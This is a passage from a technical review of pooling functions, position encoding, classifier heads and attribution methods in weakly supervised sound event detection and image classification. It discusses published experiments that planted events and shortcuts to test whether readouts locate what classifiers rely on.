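Attention pooling has a less obvious problem. In this version, the weights aₜ come from a separate layer and multiply frame scores, which is the form Jang and Kwon call conjunctive. Training also changes the weights, through

∂S/∂aₜ = (sₜ − S) / Σ aⱼ

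Training moves weight towards frames that score above S in a positive window and towards frames that score below S in a negative one. Suppose a clip without a bark has frame scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the weights have become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. S is then 0.165, so the network correctly labels the clip "no dog" even though it gives two of the three frames high bark scores. Those two frames receive very little of the gradient, so training does little to lower their scores.

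### Comparing the pooling functions on real sounds

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on data from the 2017 DCASE challenge, a yearly competition in sound recognition. They trained on 50,030 YouTube clips, mostly ten seconds long, with window-level labels for 17 kinds of vehicle and warning sounds. Another 488 clips had position labels, which they used only for scoring. Each network had convolutional layers followed by a recurrent one. The networks differed only in their pooling and in the layer that produces attention weights. They set one threshold per class using window-level labels and applied it to one-second segments.

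The error rate in the table is the number of missed, false and confused segments divided by the number of true segments. A detector that never detects anything has an error rate of 100%.

| Pooling | F1, windows | Precision, segments | Recall, segments | F1, segments | Error rate, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 84.7 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 105.9 |
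| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 84.3 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 100.6 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 102.5 |

The errors were the kinds expected from the gradients. Max pooling missed nearly three quarters of the true segments. Mean, exponential and attention pooling produced so many false alarms that reporting no events at all would have given a lower error rate. Yet four of the five pooling methods scored within 1.5 points of one another on whole windows, so the window scores would not have revealed these errors.

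The paper's example for attention is a recording with speech and bicycle noise but no bus. The frame scores for "bus" were high between 4 and 6 seconds, but the attention weight was concentrated around 8.2 seconds, where the scores were low, so the window's score for "bus" was correctly low. The paper describes such frame-level false positives as common throughout the data.

The advantage of linear softmax narrowed with more training data. A larger network, trained on over two million Audio Set clips with 527 kinds of sound and tested on the same 488 clips, had a segment F1 of 45.4 with linear softmax, 45.5 with attention and 46.8 with mean pooling. Linear softmax still had the lowest error rate, at 78.9%, against 92.0% for attention and 101.8% for mean pooling. The best choice therefore depends on how much false alarms matter.

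Differences of a point or two may also be noise. He, Shen and Zhang (2019), in *Hierarchical Pooling Structure for Weakly Labeled Sound Event Detection*, pooled in stages, from 125 frames to 25 segments, then to 5 and then to 1. With linear softmax and only two stages, a segment score p and a window score S, the gradient they derive has the same sign as

(2p − S)(2sₜ − p)

The score of a frame in a positive window therefore rises if it is above half its segment's score and the segment's score is above half the window's. It also rises if both are below half, which is hard to justify. On the challenge's evaluation clips, staged pooling raised segment F1 from 47.8 to 53.4 for linear softmax and from 45.3 to 51.4 for attention. But He and colleagues corrected the published formula for the segment weights in an erratum, where they reported that the original formula gave about the same average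 error rate as ordinary pooling and that performance fluctuated a lot between experiments.

### Matching the pooling to the event's duration

An event's duration affects which pooling works. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Power pooling*, replaced the weight sₜ in linear softmax with sₜⁿ and let the network learn a separate exponent n for each class:

S = Σ sₜⁿ⁺¹ / Σ sₜⁿ

The derivative is now positive when sₜ > S × n/(n + 1). With n = 1 this is linear softmax. As n approaches 0 it becomes mean pooling, and as n grows it approaches max pooling. For "vacuum cleaner", a long sound, the learned exponent was 0.337, which puts the dividing line at about a quarter of S, so more frames receive an upward push. With a few exceptions, classes with longer sounds had smaller exponents. The pattern also held within the 2017 DCASE data, where the training clips had only window-level labels. This is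 some evidence that a model trained on such labels can learn how long an event tends to last.

Liu and colleagues measured event-level F1, which counts a detection only if it starts within 0.2 seconds of the true onset and ends close enough to the true end. On the 2017 data, where classes average 4 to 10 seconds, max pooling scored 0.094, attention 0.130, linear softmax 0.162, mean pooling 0.165 and power pooling 0.196. On the 2019 data, where classes average 0.5 to 5 seconds, mean pooling scored lowest at 0.171, followed by exponential softmax at 0.187, max pooling at 0.256, attention at 0.320, linear softmax at 0.343 and power pooling at 0.378. These scores fit the arithmetic for the short bark and show that attention's poor result in 2018 was partly due to long sounds. The comparison is confounded, though, because the 2019 training data included 2,045 synthetic clips with position labels.

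Even with a suitable pooling function, event boundaries remain hard to find. In *Towards duration robust weakly supervised sound event detection*, Dinkel, Wu and Yu (2021) trained a network with linear softmax pooling on window-level labels only. On ten kinds of household sound, it reached an F1 of 63% for one-second segments and 36% for whole events with correct start and end times. On synthetic street scenes the figures were 65% and 23%, and dogs had the lowest event-level score of any class, at 12%. The network often identified the right second without finding the event's boundaries.

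### Mean pooling with a linear head

Most modern image classifiers use mean pooling, but over features instead of frame scores. Two things about them matter here. The layer that turns pooled features into class scores, called the head, is usually linear, and the class scores are logits, which can take any value before a final step converts them to probabilities. Let w be the head's weights for a class and b a constant. Reordering the sums, as in CAM, then gives

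S = (1/T) Σₜ [w · h(t) + b]

The window's logit is exactly the average of the logits the head would give each frame on its own, so a classifier has frame scores even if its design doesn't include them.

Averaging logits also harms short events less than averaging probabilities does. If 8 frames have a logit of 30 and the other 92 have −1, the average is 1.48, which gives a probability of 0.81 for a yes-or-no label. The network can therefore label the window correctly without raising the other frames' logits. But every frame's logit still receives the same gradient, so training on negative windows, or windows of other classes, has to bring the background logits back down.

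Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, used this identity to test five existing classifiers trained on ImageNet, each with a final grid of 7 by 7 cells. EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, while Swin and MaxViT use self-attention, which lets each cell draw on the content of others. Each cell's readout was the class with the highest of 1,000 logits. Karjauv compared these readouts with boxes around the objects and counted any cell that touched a box as an object cell. All values are percentages.

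| Model | Accuracy on whole images | Class found in at least one object cell | Object cells with the correct class | Class found in at least one background cell | Same, with the object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
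| MaxViT | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

Detection inside the object is above 90% for every model, but it requires only one correct cell. ResNet-50 passes in 94.3% of images while labeling only a third of the object cells correctly. A readout that copied the image's predicted class into all 49 cells would give no information about position, but it would pass whenever the prediction was right, about 78% to 85% of the time. It would also label roughly that share of object cells correctly, more than any of the five real maps did. These two columns therefore can't establish location without the background columns, which also count an image on the basis of a single cell.

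Swin and MaxViT predicted the correct class somewhere in the background of about 90% of images. With the object covered, this fell to between 36% and 38%. Karjauv concludes that self-attention had carried evidence from the object into background cells, which is the most natural explanation for such a large drop. Covering the background instead barely changed the share of object cells classified correctly in any model, so the object alone was usually enough for a correct local prediction.

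Some of the remaining background detections come from context. With the object covered, the attention-based models still detected "basketball" in the background of at least 96% of basketball images, and Karjauv noticed that the cells often contained players or the court. Other detections may be artefacts of the cover. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 labelled cells on the web "spider web", but some of them switched to "garden spider" when Karjauv covered the spider. When Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator instead, the web cells stayed "spider web", but covering the empty area made them switch again. So the cover itself caused at least part of the change in that image.

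Pooling can also hide correct local evidence. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers misclassify them, the networks' accuracy on whole images ranged from 3.8% to 23.3%, but the correct class was the top choice in at least one cell in 30.6% to 56.9% of images. The per-cell measure is easier because it allows up to 49 guesses per image, but it was still higher than the networks' top-five accuracy on whole images, which ranged from 16.6% to 49.2%. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so these results don't show whether the correct cell was on the object.

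Results were more mixed when Karjauv trained only a linear head on everyday scenes from COCO, using frozen features from networks that were self-supervised or trained on captions. With features from DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, the head predicted the class somewhere on the object in 93.5% of images and somewhere in the background in 93.2%. With features from the older DINOv1, it predicted the class somewhere in the background in 90.5% of images, but on the object in only 51.6%.

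The clearest evidence comes from synthetic images. Each contained three to five geometric figures from 20 classes at random positions, and its training label was the class of one figure chosen at random. The choice can't be predicted from the image, so the best possible accuracy is the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, or about 26%. A ResNet-18 and a small transformer trained from scratch both reached roughly that. Among cells that contained a figure, the ResNet predicted the class of a figure in that cell 94% of the time, and the transformer 63%. Copying one visible figure's class into every cell would score only a little above 26%, so these networks had learned which figure was where.

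Window accuracy again gave little indication that localisation was poor. With further training, the transformer's share of correct cells fell from 63% to 35.5%. Karjauv attributes the transformer's weaker result to a simple training recipe and draws no conclusion about the architecture. The synthetic set also has no context that predicts a figure, so the results show what mean pooling can learn without shortcuts.

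### Why an internal frame need not match the input

A score at frame t reflects h(t), which may contain information from elsewhere in the window. The background detections in Swin and MaxViT are one example of this problem.

In a convolutional network, each frame depends on a limited stretch of input called its receptive field. Dinkel and colleagues use five convolutional layers, each three steps wide, and halve the time resolution twice. With input frames 20 milliseconds apart, each frame after the last convolution has a receptive field of about 0.6 seconds, so the frame at 6.0 seconds can respond to sound from about 5.7 to 6.3 seconds. A recurrent layer then passes information along the sequence in both directions, which extends the receptive field to the whole clip. Self-attention can do this in a single step by adding to each frame a weighted mixture of the others, unless the design restricts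 which frames can interact.

Training on window-level labels doesn't penalize a network for shifting an event in time. With all five pooling functions, reordering the frames, along with any weights, doesn't change S. A network that scored every bark two seconds late would therefore have the same loss as one with correct timing, as long as the late scores still fell inside the clip. In a purely convolutional network, the receptive field limits the shift. A receptive field of 0.6 seconds still allows a shift of up to 0.3 seconds, enough to fail the 0.2-second tolerance for onsets. In a network with recurrence or unrestricted self-attention, the only limit is the length of the window.

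Training may not favor displacing events either, and the segment scores of recurrent networks show that large shifts aren't typical. But the possibility of such shifts complicates the comparison of pooling functions, since the networks in all four sound studies above had recurrent layers. Dinkel and colleagues observe that attention pooling seems to suit networks without such layers, while max pooling and linear softmax have done well in networks with them. A ranking of pooling functions from one architecture may therefore not hold for another.

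### Absolute position in convolutional networks

So far, "position" has meant where the event is, but a network can also encode where each frame lies within the window, whether or not there is an event. It can do this because networks usually pad the input with zeros at the edges to keep the output the same length, and the zeros mark the edges. A convolution without padding can't encode a frame's position, because it applies the same filter everywhere.

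If a filter adds each frame to its two neighbours and the input is 1 everywhere, padding both ends with zeros makes the first layer output 2, 3, 3, …, 3, 3, 2. A second layer with the same filter and padding outputs 5, 8, 9, …, 9, 8, 5. Each layer extends the edge's effect one frame further in, so a deep network can spread it across the whole window.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured position information with a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from the features of a frozen network. They trained the probe, a single convolutional layer without padding, to output a horizontal ramp, in which each pixel's value is its distance from the left edge, whatever the picture showed. The rank correlation between its output and the true ramp, where 1 is perfect, was 0.742 on features from VGG-16 and 0.933 on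 features from ResNet-152, both trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. Working directly on the image, the probe scored 0.012, so it wasn't computing position by itself.

Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the score to 0.381. This suggests that padding is a main source of position information, although removing it also gave the later layers inputs unlike those in training. Adding a border of zeros around the image for the probe alone raised its score from 0.012 to 0.274, and doubling the border raised it to 0.397. This evidence is more direct because only the padding changed.

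Pooling doesn't necessarily remove information about position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that convolutional networks can learn filters that respond only at particular places, and that the effect reaches far from the edge of the image because receptive fields are large. Even one convolutional layer followed by max pooling over all positions could classify an object's location. Max pooling discards the place where a filter responded, but if the filter responds only near the left edge, a high value after pooling still shows that something was near that edge.

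Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, found that position can be recovered after mean pooling. They placed small photographs on a black grid and trained a network to name the photograph's grid cell from the pooled features. It was right every time, even with 49 cells. When they shuffled the order of the features after pooling, accuracy with 49 cells fell to 21.4%, so position was encoded in which features were active. Position could also be decoded from a frozen ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet. The 49-cell result held with three kinds of padding, including two that don't use zeros, which suggests that zero padding isn't the only source of position information.

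In *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024), networks predicted how objects would move while artificial values replaced the picture of their surroundings. When those values were uniform and the padding copied the edge values, every place looked the same and the network couldn't encode position. A fixed pattern of random values was enough to provide position information. By analogy, a hum or jingle that occurs at the same times in every recording could give a network information about time within the clip. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) reports that a drone's navigation network performed about as well without an explicit encoding of position, and attributes this to zero padding. This evidence is indirect, because the network may have needed little position information.

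### What a position probe shows

A successful probe of this kind shows that a frame's features contain the frame's own coordinates, but not that they contain the event's position. Islam and colleagues got a correlation of 0.987 from ResNet features on an entirely black image, which contains no object to locate. To test the preservation claim, a probe would have to predict when the bark starts, on clips where the bark's timing varies independently of everything else. This requires position labels for at least some clips, or events that the experimenter inserts.

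The correlation depends on the strength of the probe as well as on the features. On VGG-16, widening the probe's filter from one cell to seven raised the correlation from 0.542 to 0.828, and giving the probe three layers instead of one raised it from 0.742 to 0.830. The correlation also rose with depth in the network, from 0.101 in the first block of VGG-16 to 0.657 in the fifth, which fits the idea that the effect of the edge spreads inwards layer by layer.

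A probe also doesn't show that the classifier uses the information it detects. To test whether networks use position information, Islam, Kowal and colleagues ranked features by how much of it they carried and set the top ones to zero. In the pedestrian detector Faster R-CNN, removing the top 100 position features raised the overall error measure from 30.3 to 34.4, while removing 100 random features raised it to 31.9. In another detector, CSP, the error rose by 1.3 points when position features were removed and by 0.5 when random ones were. Both detectors were trained on position labels, so their use of position is unsurprising, but the study reported a similar effect in networks trained to recognise objects.

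Moving the object tests the response to absolute position more directly. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet kept its prediction for 87.4% of images after random shifts of up to 16 pixels. Some of the changed predictions may be due to what entered or left the picture at its edges. The effect also depends on the network and its training. *CNNs Can Learn To Be Invariant To Translation* cites many reports of networks that performed at chance when objects appeared in untrained places, but also one in which mean pooling made VGG-16 perfectly invariant. Absolute position can therefore affect the output of a network with mean pooling, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

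### The classifier head can change the map

The head is a small part of most networks, but it can change which positions a readout highlights even when the layers before it stay fixed. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze image networks, trained new heads on their features and compared the resulting attributions. Using mosaics of photographs from different classes, they measured how much of each class's positive attribution fell on the photograph of that class.

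The choice of loss mattered most. Softmax cross-entropy, the conventional loss, makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so raising one lowers others, whereas binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. Switching from softmax to binary cross-entropy raised the score from 52% to 92% on DINO features and from 19% to 51% on features from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Attributions were computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the features layer by layer, back to the input. How the head was trained affected the maps more than how the rest of the network was trained.

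They suggest the explanation is that softmax ignores any change shared by all the logits. Adding the same vector Δ to the weights of every class changes every logit by Δ · h, so the predictions and the loss stay identical, but the CAM map for a class changes from w · h(t) to (w + Δ) · h(t). They built two heads that were equivalent in this way and scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

Suppose the "dog" map has a value of 4 on a bark and 1 on birdsong, and the map for the only other class, "cat", is 0 on both. Adding 6 to both maps on the birdsong changes the "dog" map to 4 and 7. It now peaks on the birdsong, which could mislead someone looking for the bark, although every prediction about whole clips stays the same. The difference between the two maps is still 4 on the bark and 1 on the birdsong, so it still peaks on the bark. Karjauv's readout also avoids the problem, because the highest-scoring class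 in a cell stays the same when all classes shift together. The problem doesn't arise in sound detectors that score each event separately with binary cross-entropy.

However, binary cross-entropy did not consistently improve Grad-CAM on conventional networks. A more complex head can also make localisation worse. When Karjauv replaced the linear head of a ResNet-18 with three layers, accuracy on whole images rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells classified correctly fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. With a nonlinear head, the window's score is no longer the average of the cells' scores, and the head may rely on combinations of features that exist only after pooling. In a small transformer, the same change lowered the share only from 49.7% to 47.4%, perhaps because self-attention had already combined features from different cells. Gairola and colleagues also found that conventional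 multi-layer heads lowered the mosaic score on ImageNet, but heads built from B-cos layers, which encourage weights to align with their inputs, raised both accuracy and localisation.

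## Experiments with planted events and planted shortcuts

To check any claim about where an event lies, we need to know its position. If we insert the event ourselves, we know this without annotating anything. For example, we can mix a recorded bark into a clip without a dog, starting at 6.0 seconds. We also control how loud the bark is, what surrounds it and which other sounds predict the label.

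To find out what a classifier learned, we can plant a shortcut alongside the event, train the classifier, and then break the link between the two in the test windows. The window scores alone then show which one the classifier relies on. We can also compare a readout's frame scores with the planted times to check whether it marks the event. It makes sense to test the classifier before the readout, because a readout that misses a planted bark may accurately reflect a classifier that doesn't use barks.

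### A marker that changes sides

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built datasets that a classifier can solve by either of two rules, only one of which respects the OR rule. They call them algorithmic unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on software. In the simplest test, a frame is a list of 16 random numbers and a window is an unordered collection of frames. There are three kinds of frame:

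- In a background frame, the numbers have mean 0 and variance 1.
- In an event frame, they have either mean 1 and variance 1, or mean 0 and variance 3. A positive window contains one to four event frames.
- In a marker frame, all the numbers are close to −10. Raff and Holt call this frame "poison".

The marker appears only in negative windows during training and only in positive windows at test time:

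| Frame | Training, negative | Training, positive | Test, negative | Test, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Event | no | yes | no | yes |
| Marker | yes | no | no | yes |

The rules "positive if an event is present" and "positive if the marker is absent" both fit the training windows perfectly. On the test windows, a classifier that learned the event rule would rank every positive above every negative, for an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 1, while one that learned the marker rule would rank every negative above every positive, for an AUC of 0. A model fails the test if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 at test time.

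The marker rule violates the OR rule, under which adding a frame can never turn a positive window negative. A classifier that follows the marker rule labels a training window positive because the marker is missing, so even a perfectly faithful readout would have no frame to mark as evidence for the label.

Raff and Holt trained each neural network on 100,000 windows and tested it on 10,000.

| Model | How it scores a window | Training AUC | Test AUC |
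|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | maximum of frame scores | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | infers frame labels, then uses the top frame | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | pools features, then classifies | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling (Ilse et al.) | pools features, then classifies | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | transformer, then classifies | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | graph network, then classifies | 1.000 | 0.000 |
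| Hopfield | associative memory, then classifies | 0.495 | 0.488 |

Four popular models had a perfect ranking on the training data and a perfectly reversed one on the test data. Raff and Holt also count the Hopfield network as a failure, but it never learned the training data, so by their own criterion its test score is not evidence of which rule it tends to learn.

The structure of mi-Net explains why it passes. Its window score is the maximum of its frame scores, and

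max(s(1), …, s(T), s(marker)) ≥ max(s(1), …, s(T))

so adding a marker can raise the window score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. The marker rule requires the marker to lower the score. The four networks that failed have an unrestricted layer after pooling. If a pooled feature z is 1 when the marker is present and 0 otherwise, that layer can compute S = 5 − 10z and label every training window correctly without using the event.

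This protection does not cover a marker that appears only in *positive* training windows. In that case, "marker present" would have fitted the labels and respected the OR rule, so mi-Net could have learned it. A collar that rattles whenever the dog barks is this kind of shortcut. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that a network ignores context that accompanies the event.

Raff and Holt warn that their tests are "not certificates of correctness". They give the example of SIL, an older method that gives every frame its window's label and is not designed to follow the OR rule, but still had a test AUC of 0.998. This fits Doran and Ray's finding that such simple labelling can be enough to rank event frames first.

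Results also varied between tests. In the second test, a window is positive only if it contains two different kinds of event, and a marker again switches class between training and test. Attention pooling passed with 1.000 and mi-Net scored 0.000. Raff and Holt attribute mi-Net's result to overfitting rather than to the marker, since removing the marker made no difference. A network that takes the maximum over single frames cannot require both kinds of event. The third test has no marker. Negative training windows contain one or two copies of a single kind of event, but negative test windows contain 35 to 40 copies, so the test detects networks that count event frames without distinguishing the two kinds. TransMIL scored 1.000 on this test, attention pooling 0.477, SIL 0.180 and GNN-MIL 0.000.

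In *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025) later used all three tests to check a network they had designed to respect the OR rule. It passed, with test AUCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915. They report that many newer models, including ones for pathology, still have an unrestricted layer after pooling.

### Does failing the test mean a network can't learn the event?

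Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the labels cannot reveal that a network has learned the marker rule. The marker is also much easier to detect. Over all 16 numbers, the centre of the event frames with mean 1 is 4 standard deviations from the centre of the background, while the marker is 40 away. A failure therefore shows only that the network uses an easier cue when its structure allows it to, and the network might still detect the event if the labels required it to.

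Raff and Holt's argument depends on knowledge from outside the training data. If a slide is cancerous only when it contains cancer cells, a model that can diagnose cancer from the absence of something else may fail in a new hospital. This is a good reason to prefer a constrained model when the OR rule is known to hold. But the test doesn't measure how often real datasets contain a cue that appears only in negative windows, or how often networks learn to use it.

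Dhrubo and colleagues assume more than the test shows when they describe unconstrained models as cheating. On CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides, the unconstrained model DSMIL had an AUC of 0.894 and their own model had 0.856. We can't tell from these scores whether DSMIL used a forbidden cue or was a better classifier.

A simple variation would show whether a network that failed the original test cannot learn the event, or can learn it but uses the marker instead. We could put the marker in half of the training windows of each kind, so that only the event rule fits the labels. If the network passes after this training, it was able to learn the event all along. Varying the proportions would show how reliable a shortcut has to be before the network uses it.

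Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, separated what a network can represent from what training finds. Their windows have 15 to 45 frames with 768 numbers each, only one of which carries any information. In a positive window, that number has mean 2 instead of 0 in three neighbouring frames at a random position. Its variance is 1 everywhere. Since the experimenters wrote the rule that generates the data, they could also write down the best possible classifier. Let x(t) be the informative number in frame t. The evidence that the run starts at frame u is

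E(u) = exp(2[x(u) + x(u+1) + x(u+2)] − 6)

and the evidence that the window is positive is the average of E(u) over all possible starts. Three neighbouring values of 2 give E = e⁶, or about 400. A lone value of 3 between two zeros gives E = 1, which is no evidence either way. A network that takes the maximum over single frames would prefer the lone 3.

The best classifier of whole windows thus computes a score E(u) for every position u as an intermediate step. If the window is positive, dividing E(u) by the sum over all positions gives the probability that the run starts at u. In this task, at least, an ideal classifier already computes the scores needed to locate the run.

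Even with 10,000 training windows, max, mean and attention pooling had AUCs at least 0.04 below the ideal classifier's, and TransMIL's was at least 0.03 below. The best method, which smooths features across neighbouring frames, came within 0.014. Harvey and colleagues could set TransMIL's weights by hand so that it closely matched the ideal classifier. Its structure was therefore good enough, but training did not produce those weights. They measured only window scores, so it is unknown whether the networks that fell short also located the run incorrectly.

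### Watermarks and lightness

Raff and Holt's marker predicts the label perfectly, whereas a real shortcut usually predicts it only some of the time. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a partial shortcut in photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. They made three versions of the data by laying a translucent watermark over the upper part of some pictures. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and in the third version none did. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the AUC multiplied by 100.

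| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had learned to use it. They still scored 86.3 on pictures without watermarks, so they had also learned a good deal about the animals. The balanced networks did about equally well on every test set. This is a clean test of the response claim that needs neither a readout nor the animal's position.

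Clark and colleagues then asked whether attributions reveal this difference. They applied five methods, including integrated gradients, and divided the average size of the attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 for pictures with a watermark and about 1 for the same pictures without one, regardless of the training data. If attributions reflected what a network relies on, the ratio should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. For integrated gradients, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 64% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had confounded or balanced training explained only 2%. Across the five methods, the ranges were 45% to 67% for the watermark and 2% to 3% for the training.

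They concluded that the methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in the picture. To test this, they repeated the experiment with brightness coded in reverse, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to the area it covered. With integrated gradients, it did so in the confounded and balanced networks but caused no visible shift in the third group. The reason may be that the formula for integrated gradients multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so with a baseline of zero, a pixel coded as 0 gets no attribution however strongly the network responds to it.

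A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The AUC of networks trained on this version fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when lightness no longer predicted the class, so they relied on lightness even more than networks had relied on the watermark. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel a larger share of the attribution in brighter pictures, whatever the network had learned. Because lightness covers the entire picture, this experiment tests whether attributions are faithful to the network, not whether they find the right location.

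Both experiments are strong evidence that these methods, used in this way, can't show whether a network has learned a shortcut. They are weaker evidence that the maps have little to do with the network. The maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without watermarks. But watermarks also lowered those networks' AUC from 89.8 to 87.1 on the balanced test set, so the networks did respond to them, and some of the importance may have been faithful. Clark and colleagues used the size of the attributions without their sign, which hides whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". They tested one type of network and did not test frame scores, CAM or Grad-CAM.

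An attribution may highlight a planted event only because the event stands out from its surroundings, which would make the readout seem better than it is.

### Integrated gradients on planted sounds

Dumpis and Virtanen used planted sounds to test whether an attribution can recover the times of sounds from a classifier that doesn't output them. They mixed one to three household sounds, from ten classes such as speech, dishes and dogs, into ten-second stretches of domestic background noise. Each sound lasted between 0.25 and 4.2 seconds, started at a random time and was easy to hear, at 15 to 25 decibels above the background. The training and test clips used separate pools of sounds but shared a pool of backgrounds. After discarding clips in which three sounds overlapped, they had 823 clips for training, 96 for validation and 97 for testing.

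Dumpis and Virtanen used frozen layers from CNN14, a convolutional network already trained on Audio Set, and trained only a final linear layer with ten outputs. The clip-level classifier took the maximum of each of 2,048 features over time before applying the linear layer, while the frame-scoring classifier applied it to each of 31 frames, about 0.32 seconds apart. A third classifier had the same structure as the frame-scoring one but learned from position labels. They computed attributions using integrated gradients with 50 steps and silence as the baseline.

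| Method | Mean IoU | F1 | Pointing game | Best IoU over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.52 | 82.6% | 0.39 |
| Frame scores, clip labels | 0.42 | 0.55 | 97.3% | 0.54 |
| Frame scores, position labels | 0.45 | 0.58 | 97.9% | 0.65 |
| Random scores | 0.19 | 0.30 | 28.3% | not reported |
| Signal energy | 0.16 | 0.24 | 15.9% | not reported |

Integrated gradients did far better than random scores, so the method can recover approximate times from a classifier with no frame outputs. This result is largely due to the frozen layers, which learned from a huge collection of sounds. The 823 clips trained only the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show that a network trained from scratch on 823 labelled clips would preserve position equally well.

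Dumpis and Virtanen describe integrated gradients as approaching the frame scores, but this depends heavily on the threshold. With the best threshold for each method (last column), the gap in IoU grows from 0.03 to 0.15. Noise could explain the smaller gap but is much less likely to explain the larger one, since the IoU of individual events has a standard deviation of about 0.23 and the test set has at most a few hundred events.

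The size of the wider gap is uncertain because it isn't clear how the thresholds work. The best threshold for the classifier trained on position labels is the 28th percentile. If the percentile is taken within each clip, it marks 7.2 of the 10 seconds, so a single sound of at most 4.2 seconds could have an IoU of no more than 4.2/7.2, or 0.58. The reported value is 0.65, so either many clips contain several sounds of the same class or the percentiles aren't taken within each clip. The pointing game avoids this problem, and the frame scores do clearly better on it.

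The results also leave out the sounds that the classifier missed. Dumpis and Virtanen computed attributions only for classes with a predicted probability above 0.5. The clip-level classifier detected 98% of speech but only 17% of frying and 15% of blenders. Blenders nevertheless have one of the best IoU scores for integrated gradients, 0.63, which probably rests on a handful of clips. If we count every missed sound as an IoU of zero, the score for blenders falls to about 0.09, and speech, with 0.31, is now located much better than blenders. The average over the ten classes falls from 0.46 to about 0.25. (The class scores average 0.46 rather than the overall 0.39, so the overall figure probably gives common classes more weight.)

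Excluding missed sounds is reasonable if the aim is to test the readout alone. But anyone using the system as a detector would miss those sounds too. Excluding them may also make the comparison between classifiers unfair, if each is scored only on the sounds it detected.

The frame scores didn't do better for every class. For dogs, integrated gradients had an IoU of 0.45 and the frame scores had 0.32. For speech, integrated gradients had 0.32 and the frame scores had 0.41. Dumpis and Virtanen suggest that max pooling encourages the clip-level classifier to retain only the most distinctive moments, so attributions pick out peaks and miss the rest of a longer, varied sound.

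The watermark study raises the possibility that integrated gradients simply followed loudness. The energy baseline, which marked the loudest moments, succeeded in only 15.9% of cases, but this is weak evidence against that possibility until someone explains why the figure is so low. Every planted sound was at least 15 decibels above the background, so the loudest moment of a clip should nearly always fall inside one of its one to three sounds. If so, it should fall inside the right one at least a third of the time.

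### When the planted data contain a second cue

Planted data can also make a readout look worse than it is. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) planted short patterns in artificial sensor data and compared their own network's readout with nine others. Their network computes its output as a sum over short segments. Each series has 128 time steps and four channels of noise, and its class, one of three, determines which 16-step pattern it contains. They scored the readouts by average precision, only on series that the classifier had labelled correctly.

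In one dataset, each series also contained a strong distractor pattern unrelated to the class. Plain gradients scored 0.512, integrated gradients 0.734 and the paper's own network 0.799, against 0.392 for random scores. Another dataset had no distractor, but its last channel was shifted slightly by an amount that depended on the class. Plain gradients scored 0.148 there, worse than the 0.199 for random scores, while integrated gradients scored 0.256 and the paper's own network 0.584.

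Xie and colleagues interpret the low scores as failures of the readouts. But the shift in the last channel predicts the class, and they left it out of the correct answer on purpose. A network could learn both the shift and the pattern, and a faithful readout would then spread its scores over the whole series and be marked wrong. Telling the two explanations apart would require removing the shift from the test series and seeing whether the classifier's accuracy falls. The dataset with the distractor doesn't have this problem, because the distractor doesn't help predict the class.

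### Planting events in your own data

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes a Python package that does much of this work for sensor data and other time series. It builds each series as a sum,

x = n + f

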